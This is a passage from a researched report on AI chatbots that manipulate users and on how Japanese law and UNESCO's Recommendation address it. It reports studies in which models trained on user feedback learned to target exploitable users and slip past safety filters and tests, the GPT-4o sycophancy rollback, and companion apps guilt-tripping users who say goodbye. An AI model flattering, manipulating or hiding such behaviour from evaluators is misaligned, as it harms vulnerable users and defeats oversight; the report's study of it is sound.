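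These results came from tests in which every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The background text described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice, which is consistent with the arithmetic in the good-night example. It still learned to do this when the text didn't describe the exploitable users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

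The obvious defences worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began steering people away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of its users, so a company relying on them would not have detected the problem before release.

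It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial products. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected problems, and they described the users' weaknesses in text that the model could read. Their largest model, which showed the same pattern, had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have now. However, a companion chatbot may have months of conversation with a user from which to infer whether that person is easily led.

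### Flattery in ChatGPT and its rivals

The best-documented commercial case involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the model had the same default personality for all of them.

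The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The case therefore doesn't prove that the ratings alone were to blame.

OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' concerns. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

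Milder flattery is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

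Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. After eight rounds, those with the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two experiments with written scenarios, where believing the advice came from a person rather than an AI system made no difference. Labelling the chatbot as an AI would therefore be a weak safeguard.

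The researchers measured intentions, so what people did afterwards is unknown. Some participants in the live conversations may also have been right about their own conflict. But flattery had the same effect in the scenarios, which came from disputes where the crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong.

People also prefer to be flattered. Cheng's participants trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

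*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports contrary evidence from an experiment with 1,500 people across 30 decision settings. The AI advice was sycophantic but still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. On average, users seemed to use the information in the advice and discount the flattery, though when the researchers made the advice more sycophantic, it brought people together less. The experiment also found that market forces are not pushing towards more sycophancy, which contradicts the fear that companies will compete to flatter users. The two bodies of evidence may be compatible, because advice about a choice contains information that can correct a bias, whereas someone who describes a quarrel supplies all the facts and gets back mostly approval.

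### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

Flattery makes people want to return, but a companion chatbot can also discourage them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot data, between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations. A farewell signals to the app that the user is about to leave, and most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases that depend on people staying.

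The researchers audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. Two of the researchers coded each reply for six tactics: complaining that the user is leaving too soon, hinting at something the user will miss, claiming to be hurt, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and role-playing physical restraint.

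PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%.

Flourish shows that a companion app can work without these tactics. The audit can't show what causes them in the other apps. Chai, whose developers had published their method for maximising engagement, had the lowest rate of the five. On some apps the researchers talked to popular characters. Users create many of those on Character.ai, so a clingy reply may come from how a user wrote the character rather than from training on engagement.

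To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit, then let everyone keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

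| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user owes an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

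The abstract's claim of up to 14 times more engagement roughly fits the number of messages. Measured in time, engagement was six times higher, and the extra time was less than a minute and a half. The researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may have been in no hurry to leave.

Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people kept chatting after saying they were leaving. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed out of politeness. For example, one participant reassured a companion chatbot that said it feared being alone again. Guilt had no measurable role, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short a time to become attached to a chatbot.

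These replies are a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Market pressure may get rid of the crudest ones, since pleading and role-played restraint made people want to quit, complain publicly and see the fictional company sued. But hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people longest without provoking any of these reactions. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently not by enough to make them act on it. The researchers didn't measure trust directly. Companies therefore have the most reason to keep using the hint, since users are least likely to complain about it.

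### From engagement to emotional dependence

Concern about software that changes people's emotions is older than chatbots. In 2014, a Facebook researcher and two academic co-authors reported that the company had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012 without telling them. When the feed showed fewer positive posts, people's own posts contained about one fewer positive word per thousand. The experiment caused an outcry over consent. The effect was tiny, however, and word counts are a crude measure of feeling. A companion chatbot is a much stronger influence than an altered feed because it answers each user personally and can do so every day.

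In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested that influence by varying how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking and added it at different strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and personal). They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks.

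At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The gap in attachment widened over the month, with users of the friendlier versions on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They didn't find the friendlier versions more helpful, and a month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues compare this with dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less.

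Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and extreme warmth put people off. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about +0.28, on the friendly side of neutral. The results also suggest that the usual training data is flawed, because developers mostly collect ratings of short interactions, which overstate how much people will like a friendly chatbot after a month.

Emotional dependence is spread unevenly among people in ordinary use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most hardly ever showed a given cue. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.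 Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model's behaviour or events in users' lives caused the increases in emotional cues they saw in some people.

The same team ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, practical or free conversation. The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects from any of these assignments. People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up worse off, but the researchers had not randomly assigned the amount of use, so something else may explain the link. For example, someone whose partner moves out during the trial may both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier.

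Phang and colleagues reported some benefits of voice after adjusting for time spent. This adjustment is risky because the type of chatbot may affect how long people use it, which would make the adjusted groups no longer comparable. Another weakness is that 1,558 of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete the trial. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end and also socialised less, but neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

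### Do chatbots relieve loneliness or add to it?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The benefit also appeared over a week of daily use. Julian De Freitas, the lead author, later studied the farewells. The two findings are compatible, since a product can comfort people and also make it hard for them to leave.

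Longer trials have been less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

The largest trial, in France, had the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the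 moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that they enjoyed the conversations. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to call a friend.

Since the assignment was random, earlier loneliness among heavy users can't explain the French result. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) set out the trial's design beforehand, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked out the bad outcomes afterwards. But the trial measured the effect of asking people to have personal conversations with AI, which many of them would not otherwise have had. A lonely person who seeks out an AI companion may gain more from it or depend on it more. And since participants chose their own tools, the trial can't show which design features caused the harm.

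Outside experiments, loneliness and turning to chatbots for companionship probably each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) summarises the results in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*: lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots, and those who did so tended to be lonelier later. Measuring people repeatedly shows which change came first, but it can't rule out that something else, such as an illness, caused both.

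The randomised results are strong enough to reject the general claim that regular personal conversations with a chatbot cure loneliness. They also show that specific replies keep people talking and that a friendlier manner increases attachment. They can't show what a year with one product did to one heavy user, which is closer to what families suing chatbot companies have to prove. No ethics committee would let researchers assign a vulnerable teenager to an emotionally demanding companion chatbot for a year. But companies routinely compare versions of a chatbot on randomly chosen users, as Chai and OpenAI have described. Records of those tests could show which version kept people up at night using it, but an injured user can't see them unless the company or a court releases them.

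## Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's government asks companies not to build AI systems for the purpose of improperly manipulating people's decisions or emotions. The request is in the *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published on 31 March 2026. The ministries created the Guidelines in April 2024 by merging three older sets. They describe the Guidelines as non-binding soft law, so a company that ignores the request breaks no law.

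The Guidelines are for businesses that develop AI, provide it in products or use it in their work. A company that runs a companion app on a model it has trained is both a developer and a provider. Ten principles apply to all these businesses. The first, "human-centric", underlies the others. Under this principle, businesses should, at a minimum, not violate the human rights that the constitution guarantees or international law recognises. The second of its six items covers manipulation.

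### The clause on manipulation in Japanese and English

Under the provisional English translation, companies should not develop, provide or use AI systems that aim to manipulate how people decide, perceive or feel, or that presuppose "unconscious control". The translation omits the word *futō* (improper or unjustified), which qualifies the manipulation in the Japanese text from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A closer translation would cover AI systems that aim to improperly manipulate people's decisions, cognition or emotions, or that rely on manipulating them at a level they cannot consciously perceive.

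The missing word affects which products the clause covers. An app that helps people stop smoking may try to influence their decisions and feelings, for example by showing them a photo of their children when a craving is likely. A company that read only the English might think it had to withdraw the app. Under the Japanese text, it could argue that the influence is not improper because users signed up for it. But the ministries don't define "improper", so the gym whose chatbot exploits a customer's shame could also argue that it did nothing improper, since everything the chatbot said was true and the customer could still cancel. Shaheed's four factors (consent, awareness, power and harm) would be one way to decide, but the Guidelines don't include them or any other test.

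"Improperly" limits only the part of the clause about purpose, so a good cause doesn't excuse manipulation below conscious perception. If users must fail to perceive the stimulus itself, the clause covers little more than images that flash past too quickly to see, and excludes a chatbot's visible messages. If they only have to miss the manipulation, the clause comes close to what Susser and colleagues call covert influence, and could cover a chatbot whose users read every word without noticing the tactic. The Japanese wording favours this broader reading, because "cannot consciously perceive" describes the manipulation. But the system must also rely on people not perceiving the manipulation, so the clause may not cover a guilt trip that works even on someone who recognises it.

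The clause goes further than the human rights treaties by explicitly mentioning emotions, so nobody has to argue about whether they count as "thought".

### Dependence, filter bubbles and elections

In the rest of the item, the ministries ask companies only to watch for the risk that people depend too heavily on AI, and to take the necessary countermeasures. This could help users of companion chatbots because it applies whatever the company's purpose was. However, the ministries' example is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much when making a decision. The countermeasures they mention are training in AI's weaknesses and thinking of one's own reasons before approving an AI system's judgement. These are sensible measures for a bank clerk who approves loans, but they do little for someone who stays up late because a chatbot says it will be lonely.

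The Guidelines may support a wider reading because human dignity is one of the values behind them. The ministries contrast dignity with a society where people depend too much on AI and others use it to control their behaviour.

Under the guidelines, companies should also pay attention to uses of AI that reinforce one-sided information or values and limit people's options against their will. One example is a filter bubble, where an algorithm mostly shows people what they already like. A footnote adds that personalised answers can also be useful. Companies should handle AI output carefully where it could affect an election or a community's decisions. The ministries don't explain what this care involves, or whether a company may offer a chatbot that argues for one candidate, like those researchers used in the election experiments.

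### A companion app that learned to manipulate

In the earlier hypothetical, a companion app's training rewarded longer conversations, and its model learned to use guilt on susceptible users. Nobody at the company chose guilt as a method, so on a strict reading the company did not have the purpose of manipulating anyone.

The clause could still cover the app in two ways. First, the Japanese grammar leaves open whether the purpose must belong to the company's activity or to the system. If a system can have a purpose, Carroll and colleagues' behavioural notion of intent would fit, and a model that consistently changes its tactics to keep users talking could count. Second, the clause covers providing a system as well as developing it, so what the company learns after development could matter. A company that compares two versions, sees that one keeps people longer by making them feel guilty,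 and releases that version knows what it is providing. Whoever applies the clause would have to decide whether this knowledge counts as purpose, but no court or regulator has the task of applying it.

The safety principle is better suited to unplanned manipulation. According to this principle, companies should keep their systems under human control, with regular monitoring where necessary, because "unintended AI behaviors" could violate rights. They should also analyse risks and prepare measures in advance where a system could harm people's minds.

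Here too, the English version makes the Guidelines look stronger than they are. In it, companies "should avoid" damage to lives, bodies, minds and property. The Japanese text from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications uses "should" only for life, body and property, and "important" for not harming minds or the environment. The Guidelines therefore cover manipulation that emerges from training, but mostly under their weaker duties.

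### What a harmed user can ask the company for

The Guidelines address businesses, not consumers. The ministries class consumers as "non-business users", a category that explicitly includes people who suffer damage from AI without using it themselves. Under the Guidelines, companies should try to protect such people from unexpected disadvantages. In a footnote, the ministries also warn non-business users that they may suffer damage if they don't follow a company's instructions.

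The principle of accountability comes closest to a complaints procedure. Under this principle, companies should appoint someone responsible, decide how they will handle cases that damage stakeholders' interests, carry out that policy and report on progress as necessary. They should also let people point out errors in the system's output "as necessary". A footnote in the Japanese text says it is desirable for companies to respond appropriately when people disadvantaged by an AI system's judgement or recommendation ask for information. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to make a bad purchase could cite that footnote in a letter to the company, but would have no further recourse under the Guidelines if it didn't reply.

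The advice on records may be more useful to her. Under the guidelines, companies should keep logs of how they developed a system and what it produced, and should decide how long to keep them partly by how important the logs would be for proving liability. A log of her conversations could show what the chatbot said, and a record of the company's tests could show what the company knew.

But the Guidelines give companies little reason to look for manipulation. They ask companies to explain regularly how they are following the principles, and give examples of what to report. The examples under "Human-centric" are disinformation, diversity and inclusion, user support and sustainability. These match four of the principle's six items and leave out the two most relevant here, human dignity and manipulation. The ministries' slides, *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), also leave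 manipulation out of their summary of "Human-centric". Their slides on the appendix, *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026), list 21 examples of risks, including excessive dependence and filter bubbles, but not the manipulation of decisions or emotions. These lists are not meant to be complete, but a compliance officer who worked from the summaries could miss the clause on manipulation.

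### The AI Promotion Act and article 16

Japan also has a statute on AI, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology. Parliament passed it in May 2025 and it took full effect that September. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, explains that article 7 is the only one of the Act's 28 articles that really sets duties for companies. Companies must try to actively use AI and must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act contains no penalties.

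Article 13 requires the government to issue a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister heads, adopted the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) on 19 December 2025. It lists "excessive dependence" among the social risks of AI and asks companies to respect human dignity, but it has no clause on manipulating decisions or emotions. A footnote on fairness mentions "information manipulation", which is a different problem. The guideline also mentions contact points for users' inquiries and gives users a duty to make decisions "under human judgment and responsibility". The AI Guidelines for Business do address manipulation, but they have no statutory basis.

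Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. It requires the state to collect information about AI and to analyse cases where someone has infringed people's rights or interests by using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way. Based on its findings, the state gives companies guidance, advice or information, or takes other necessary measures. Because "in an inappropriate way" doesn't require an improper purpose, it could cover the companion app that learned to use guilt. One Asia Lawyers Group cites press reports that the government may name companies in some cases, but parliamentary committees asked the government not to burden companies excessively or demand too much disclosure. The Act gives a harmed user no procedure for starting an investigation.

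The best-known case in which the government has considered using the Act against a company involved Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. In January 2026, people were using Grok to sexualise pictures of real people, and the Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements. The company had not responded by 16 January, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama (2026) reported that the government had also asked X for a plan and might issue guidance under the Act if nothing improved. There appears to be no reported case of guidance about a system that manipulated its own users.

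The government plans to strengthen the Act. A government panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November that would give the state more authority and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) puts the maximum fine for disobeying an order at 100 million yen (about $628,000) and mentions on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year.

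These powers might not reach a companion app. An earlier draft would have imposed safety duties only on companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of capability, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), and a companion app can run on a small model. All the reported powers also belong to the state. Compensation is a separate matter, and a government panel has only just begun talks on AI liability, according to the headline of *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

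### Compensation and cancellation under ordinary law

For now, a harmed user has to rely on laws that parliament wrote without chatbots in mind. Article 19 of Japan's constitution protects her freedom of thought, but she can't sue the company directly for violating it. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that article 19 governs relations between the state and individuals, and affects private disputes only through the general rules of the Civil Code. That case concerned a man whose employer refused to keep him on after his trial period because he had concealed his student activism. The user also can't complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, because Japan has not accepted the Covenant's Optional Protocol.

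Under Japanese tort law, Article 709 of the Civil Code entitles people to compensation from anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes their rights or legally protected interests. Because negligence is enough, a user doesn't have to prove that a company meant to manipulate her. A judge might also consult the Guidelines to decide what a careful company would have done, which would give them some indirect legal effect even though they are non-binding.

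She would still have to show that the law protects the interest at stake. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld damages for a Jehovah's Witness whose doctors had not told her that they would give her a transfusion if her life depended on it. Their silence had denied her the chance to decide whether to have the operation, and the court treated that decision as part of her personality rights. In 2003, however, it refused damages for distress to homeowners who said their insurer had not properly explained earthquake cover. Their decision about insurance concerned only property, and the court saw no special circumstances. By analogy, a user would have a stronger claim if a chatbot steered her away from medical treatment than if it persuaded her to buy a subscription.

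Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Since a 1975 judgment on medical negligence, Japanese courts have required a high degree of probability, enough that an ordinary person would have no doubt. On the simplest assumption, the manipulative chatbot in the Gemini experiment on investment funds caused slightly fewer than half of the switches among the people who talked to it. An average effect like this is far too low to meet that standard, so the user would need evidence about her own case, such as messages showing that she rejected the product until the chatbot brought up her fears.

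The Consumer Contract Act lets consumers cancel a contract if the seller used one of the improper sales practices it lists. One is a false statement about an important matter, and the consumer doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive her. Another, which Parliament added in 2018 to target swindlers who date their victims in order to sell them things, seems well suited to companion chatbots. It applies when an inexperienced consumer has romantic feelings for the person making the sale and wrongly believes they are mutual, and the seller knowingly exploits this by saying the relationship will end unless she signs.

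An AI companion that tells a lonely 19-year-old it will have to leave him unless he buys the premium plan fits that description closely. But the Act refers to a *person* making the sale, and to a seller who knows about the mistaken belief. The company could reply that software is not a person and that none of its staff knew about this customer. No reported judgment seems to address this point.

A consumer who cancels usually gets her money back, but not compensation for distress. She can cancel only if the sales practice led to the contract, so this remedy may not help the gym customer, who failed to end an existing one. Government-certified consumer organisations can also ask a court to order a business to stop using the practices listed in the Act.

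Under the Product Liability Act, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and causation, but not negligence. The Act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which excludes software on its own. If a toy with a built-in chatbot harmed a child, the manufacturer could be liable because the software is part of the toy, but the Act would not cover the same chatbot as a phone app. The damage must also be to life, body or property, so distress alone would not be enough.

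In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to civil liability for AI under existing law. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the guide distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that they rely on instead of their own judgement. A manipulative AI companion fits neither category well, because it causes harm through decisions that users still think are their own.

### Japan's case for soft law

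The ministries chose guidelines for practical reasons. Japan's population is ageing and its workforce is shrinking, and the ministries see AI as part of the solution. They argue that laws take time to write and enforce while the technology keeps changing, and that detailed obligations could hold back innovation. They therefore set goals and let companies decide how to meet them, with stricter measures for greater risks. The ministries say they consulted about 100 experts, including people from consumer groups, and they revise the text regularly. A statute on manipulation would also need one definition, and philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about intent, covertness and harm.

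Companies also face pressure under soft law. The ministries warn them that they may lose business if society finds their efforts inadequate. Larger customers can write the Guidelines into contracts, and courts can still apply the Civil Code. Supporters can also argue that the proposed penalties show the system is working as planned. When parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, its committees asked the government to consider regulation if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

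This argument for starting with guidelines is good, but it is weaker for manipulation than for most other risks. Concern for their reputation restrains companies only if people notice what they are doing, and the experiments on hidden aims and farewells suggest that users often miss effective manipulation or don't mind it enough to complain. Reports to the public could correct this, but the ministries' examples of what to report don't include manipulation.

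Japan has not used the speed of soft law to update its clause on manipulation either. The clause is the same in version 1.1, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in March 2025, and version 1.2. In the year between them, researchers published experiments on flattery, guilt trips and attachment to chatbots. The next update is due in March 2027 and will focus on AI agents and robots, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026).

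The argument about innovation applies to detailed technical rules, and isn't a reason to deny a harmed person any way to enforce a broad one. The Civil Code's negligence rule is also broad and leaves companies free to choose their methods, yet people can sue under it. Japan could keep flexible guidelines on how to avoid manipulation and still give users a right to an answer, or make companies disclose their test records when a user shows signs of serious harm. Companies could then face many weak claims, since almost anyone who regrets a decision could blame a chatbot. Requiring users to show serious harm would reduce that risk.

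### Who can complain, and what they can get

The table answers the five questions for Japan. It leaves out the non-judicial complaint bodies, which can mediate but not impose a result.

| Question | Guidelines and AI Promotion Act | Civil courts |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | Anyone can write to the company, but nobody has a right to an answer | The harmed person; certified consumer organisations, against listed sales practices |
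| To whom? | The company's contact point, if it has one; only the state can act under article 16 | The ordinary courts |
| What must they prove? | For the clause, an improper purpose or reliance on imperceptible manipulation; for article 16, improper or inappropriate use that infringed someone's rights or interests | In tort, fault, a protected interest, damage and causation; for cancellation, a listed sales practice that led to the contract |
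| What can the body order? | Nothing binding; the state can give guidance and advice, and perhaps name the company | Compensation, a refund and sometimes an order to stop |
| What have complainants obtained? | No known result on manipulation | No known judgment on manipulation by an AI system |

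## The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states unanimously adopted a global standard on AI, published as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Recommendation is soft law and mainly lists things that governments should do, whereas Japan's Guidelines ask companies not to build manipulative AI. None of its 141 paragraphs defines manipulation, but the idea appears in at least eight of them, in passages on peace, education, impact assessment and health.

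### Eight paragraphs on influence

Paragraph 24, which comes closest to a rule against manipulation, provides that AI systems should not undermine people's "freedom and autonomous decision-making". Because this wording concerns effects rather than intent, it could cover a companion app whose model learned to use guilt, even if nobody at the company chose that tactic. But the paragraph belongs to a passage on peaceful societies, and the drafters didn't explain when influence undermines a decision and when it only informs one.

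Paragraph 125 of the Recommendation calls on States to write guidelines on how people and robots interact, with particular attention to uses such as toy robots, chatbots and companion robots. It ends by calling for "special attention" to the possibility of using AI to manipulate and abuse human cognitive biases, but doesn't specify who should pay this attention or what they should do about any manipulation they find. The reference to cognitive biases is also narrow. A companion chatbot that claims to be hurt when its user leaves appeals to the user's guilt or politeness, and neither is obviously a cognitive bias. "Using AI to manipulate" also suggests that someone intends the manipulation, but an app can learn to use guilt without anyone planning it.

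Paragraph 127 is more practical. States should ensure that users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system that imitates one, and can effectively refuse the interaction and ask for a human. The gym customer could then insist on cancelling through an employee. The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit are a clear example of what the paragraph is meant to prevent. Users of companion apps would gain less, since they already know they are talking to software. They can refuse only by leaving, and it is debatable whether they can do so "effectively" when the app responds to "goodbye" by trying to make them feel guilty.

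The other five paragraphs are mostly about research and education:

- Paragraph 44 recommends public education, so that people can make informed decisions about using AI and "be protected from undue influence".
- Paragraph 51 asks states, companies and civil society to investigate how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions.
- Paragraph 124 asks states to set up research on harms to mental health, including social isolation and addiction, and on how to regulate them.
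- Paragraph 128 asks states to raise awareness of systems that recognise and mimic human emotions, and to assess the ethical implications, especially for children.
- Paragraph 129 asks states to encourage research on the long-term effects of interacting with AI, particularly on children and young people.

Asking for research made sense in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when there was little evidence about companion chatbots. Researchers have since run some of the studies that UNESCO's members wanted, such as the month-long trials on attachment and loneliness. But the Recommendation doesn't set out what a government should do if such studies find harm. Education may not offer much protection either. Most people in the trial of assistants with a hidden aim didn't notice the aim, though the researchers didn't test whether training would have helped.

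None of the eight paragraphs recommends that states ban manipulation. The Recommendation is blunter about other uses of AI. Under paragraph 26, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Paragraph 122 is also stronger, recommending that states regulate AI for mental health so that it is safe, effective and scientifically proven. This could cover a chatbot sold as a therapist, and perhaps one marketed as a cure for loneliness, but a company could probably avoid such regulation by selling the same chatbot as entertainment.

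### From the 2020 drafts to the adopted text

A group of 24 independent experts wrote the early drafts in 2020. In May, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) had no wording on manipulation, though the experts wanted to prevent AI from "disempowering" children. By September, they had added "undue influence" and the paragraph on mental health, which appear in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The rest of the language on manipulation came later, and the language on duties and remedies became weaker in some places and stronger in others.

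| Subject and final paragraph number | Draft of September 2020 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of cognitive biases (125) | Nothing | Deserves "special attention" |
| Autonomous decision-making (24) | Nothing | AI should not undermine it |
| AI that mimics emotions (128) | Nothing specific | States should raise awareness and assess it |
| Knowing that one is dealing with an AI (127) | A right that states should protect | No longer a "right", but states should ensure it, and people should be able to refuse |
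| Redress for harm (55) | For harm to users | For harm to anyone |
| Liability rules (68) | States should introduce or clarify them | States should do so "where necessary" |
| Remedy for discrimination (29) | There should be "a possibility" of one | An "effective remedy" should be available |
| UNESCO's principles (135) | States and others "must" respect them | They "should" respect them |

By September 2020, the experts had already dropped two ideas from the May draft that would have helped injured people. Under the May draft, states were to ensure that harms to users could be "investigated, punished, and redressed", but the September draft omitted "punished". The experts also removed a call for a way for users to report bias and stereotypes. This wouldn't have covered manipulation, but it was the closest the drafts came to a complaints channel for ordinary users.

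Governments then negotiated the text in April and June 2021. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), some objected to calling anything a right that wasn't in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The delegates therefore removed the word "right" from passages on access to information and on being told about algorithmic processing, but kept it for privacy. This may also be why the text no longer gives users a "right" to know that they are dealing with an AI system. Russia proposed that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already obvious, but accepted the wording. The rapporteur names the states behind several changes, but not who proposed the sentence on manipulation.

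### What an injured person could get from it

Paragraph 55 is the most useful provision for a user who wants compensation after a companion chatbot has isolated her over several months. Under it, states should ensure that harms caused through AI systems are investigated and redressed, and should enact "strong enforcement mechanisms and remedial actions" for this purpose, including procedures run by the companies themselves. The paragraph isn't limited to particular kinds of harm, so it can cover manipulation.

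A person harmed by a chatbot can't use paragraph 55 of the Recommendation until her government acts on it. The drafters left each state to decide what counts as harm, how a claimant proves that a chatbot caused it, and what a court can order. A state could pass a law that compensates people for physical injury and lost money but not for loneliness, and still say it had followed the Recommendation.

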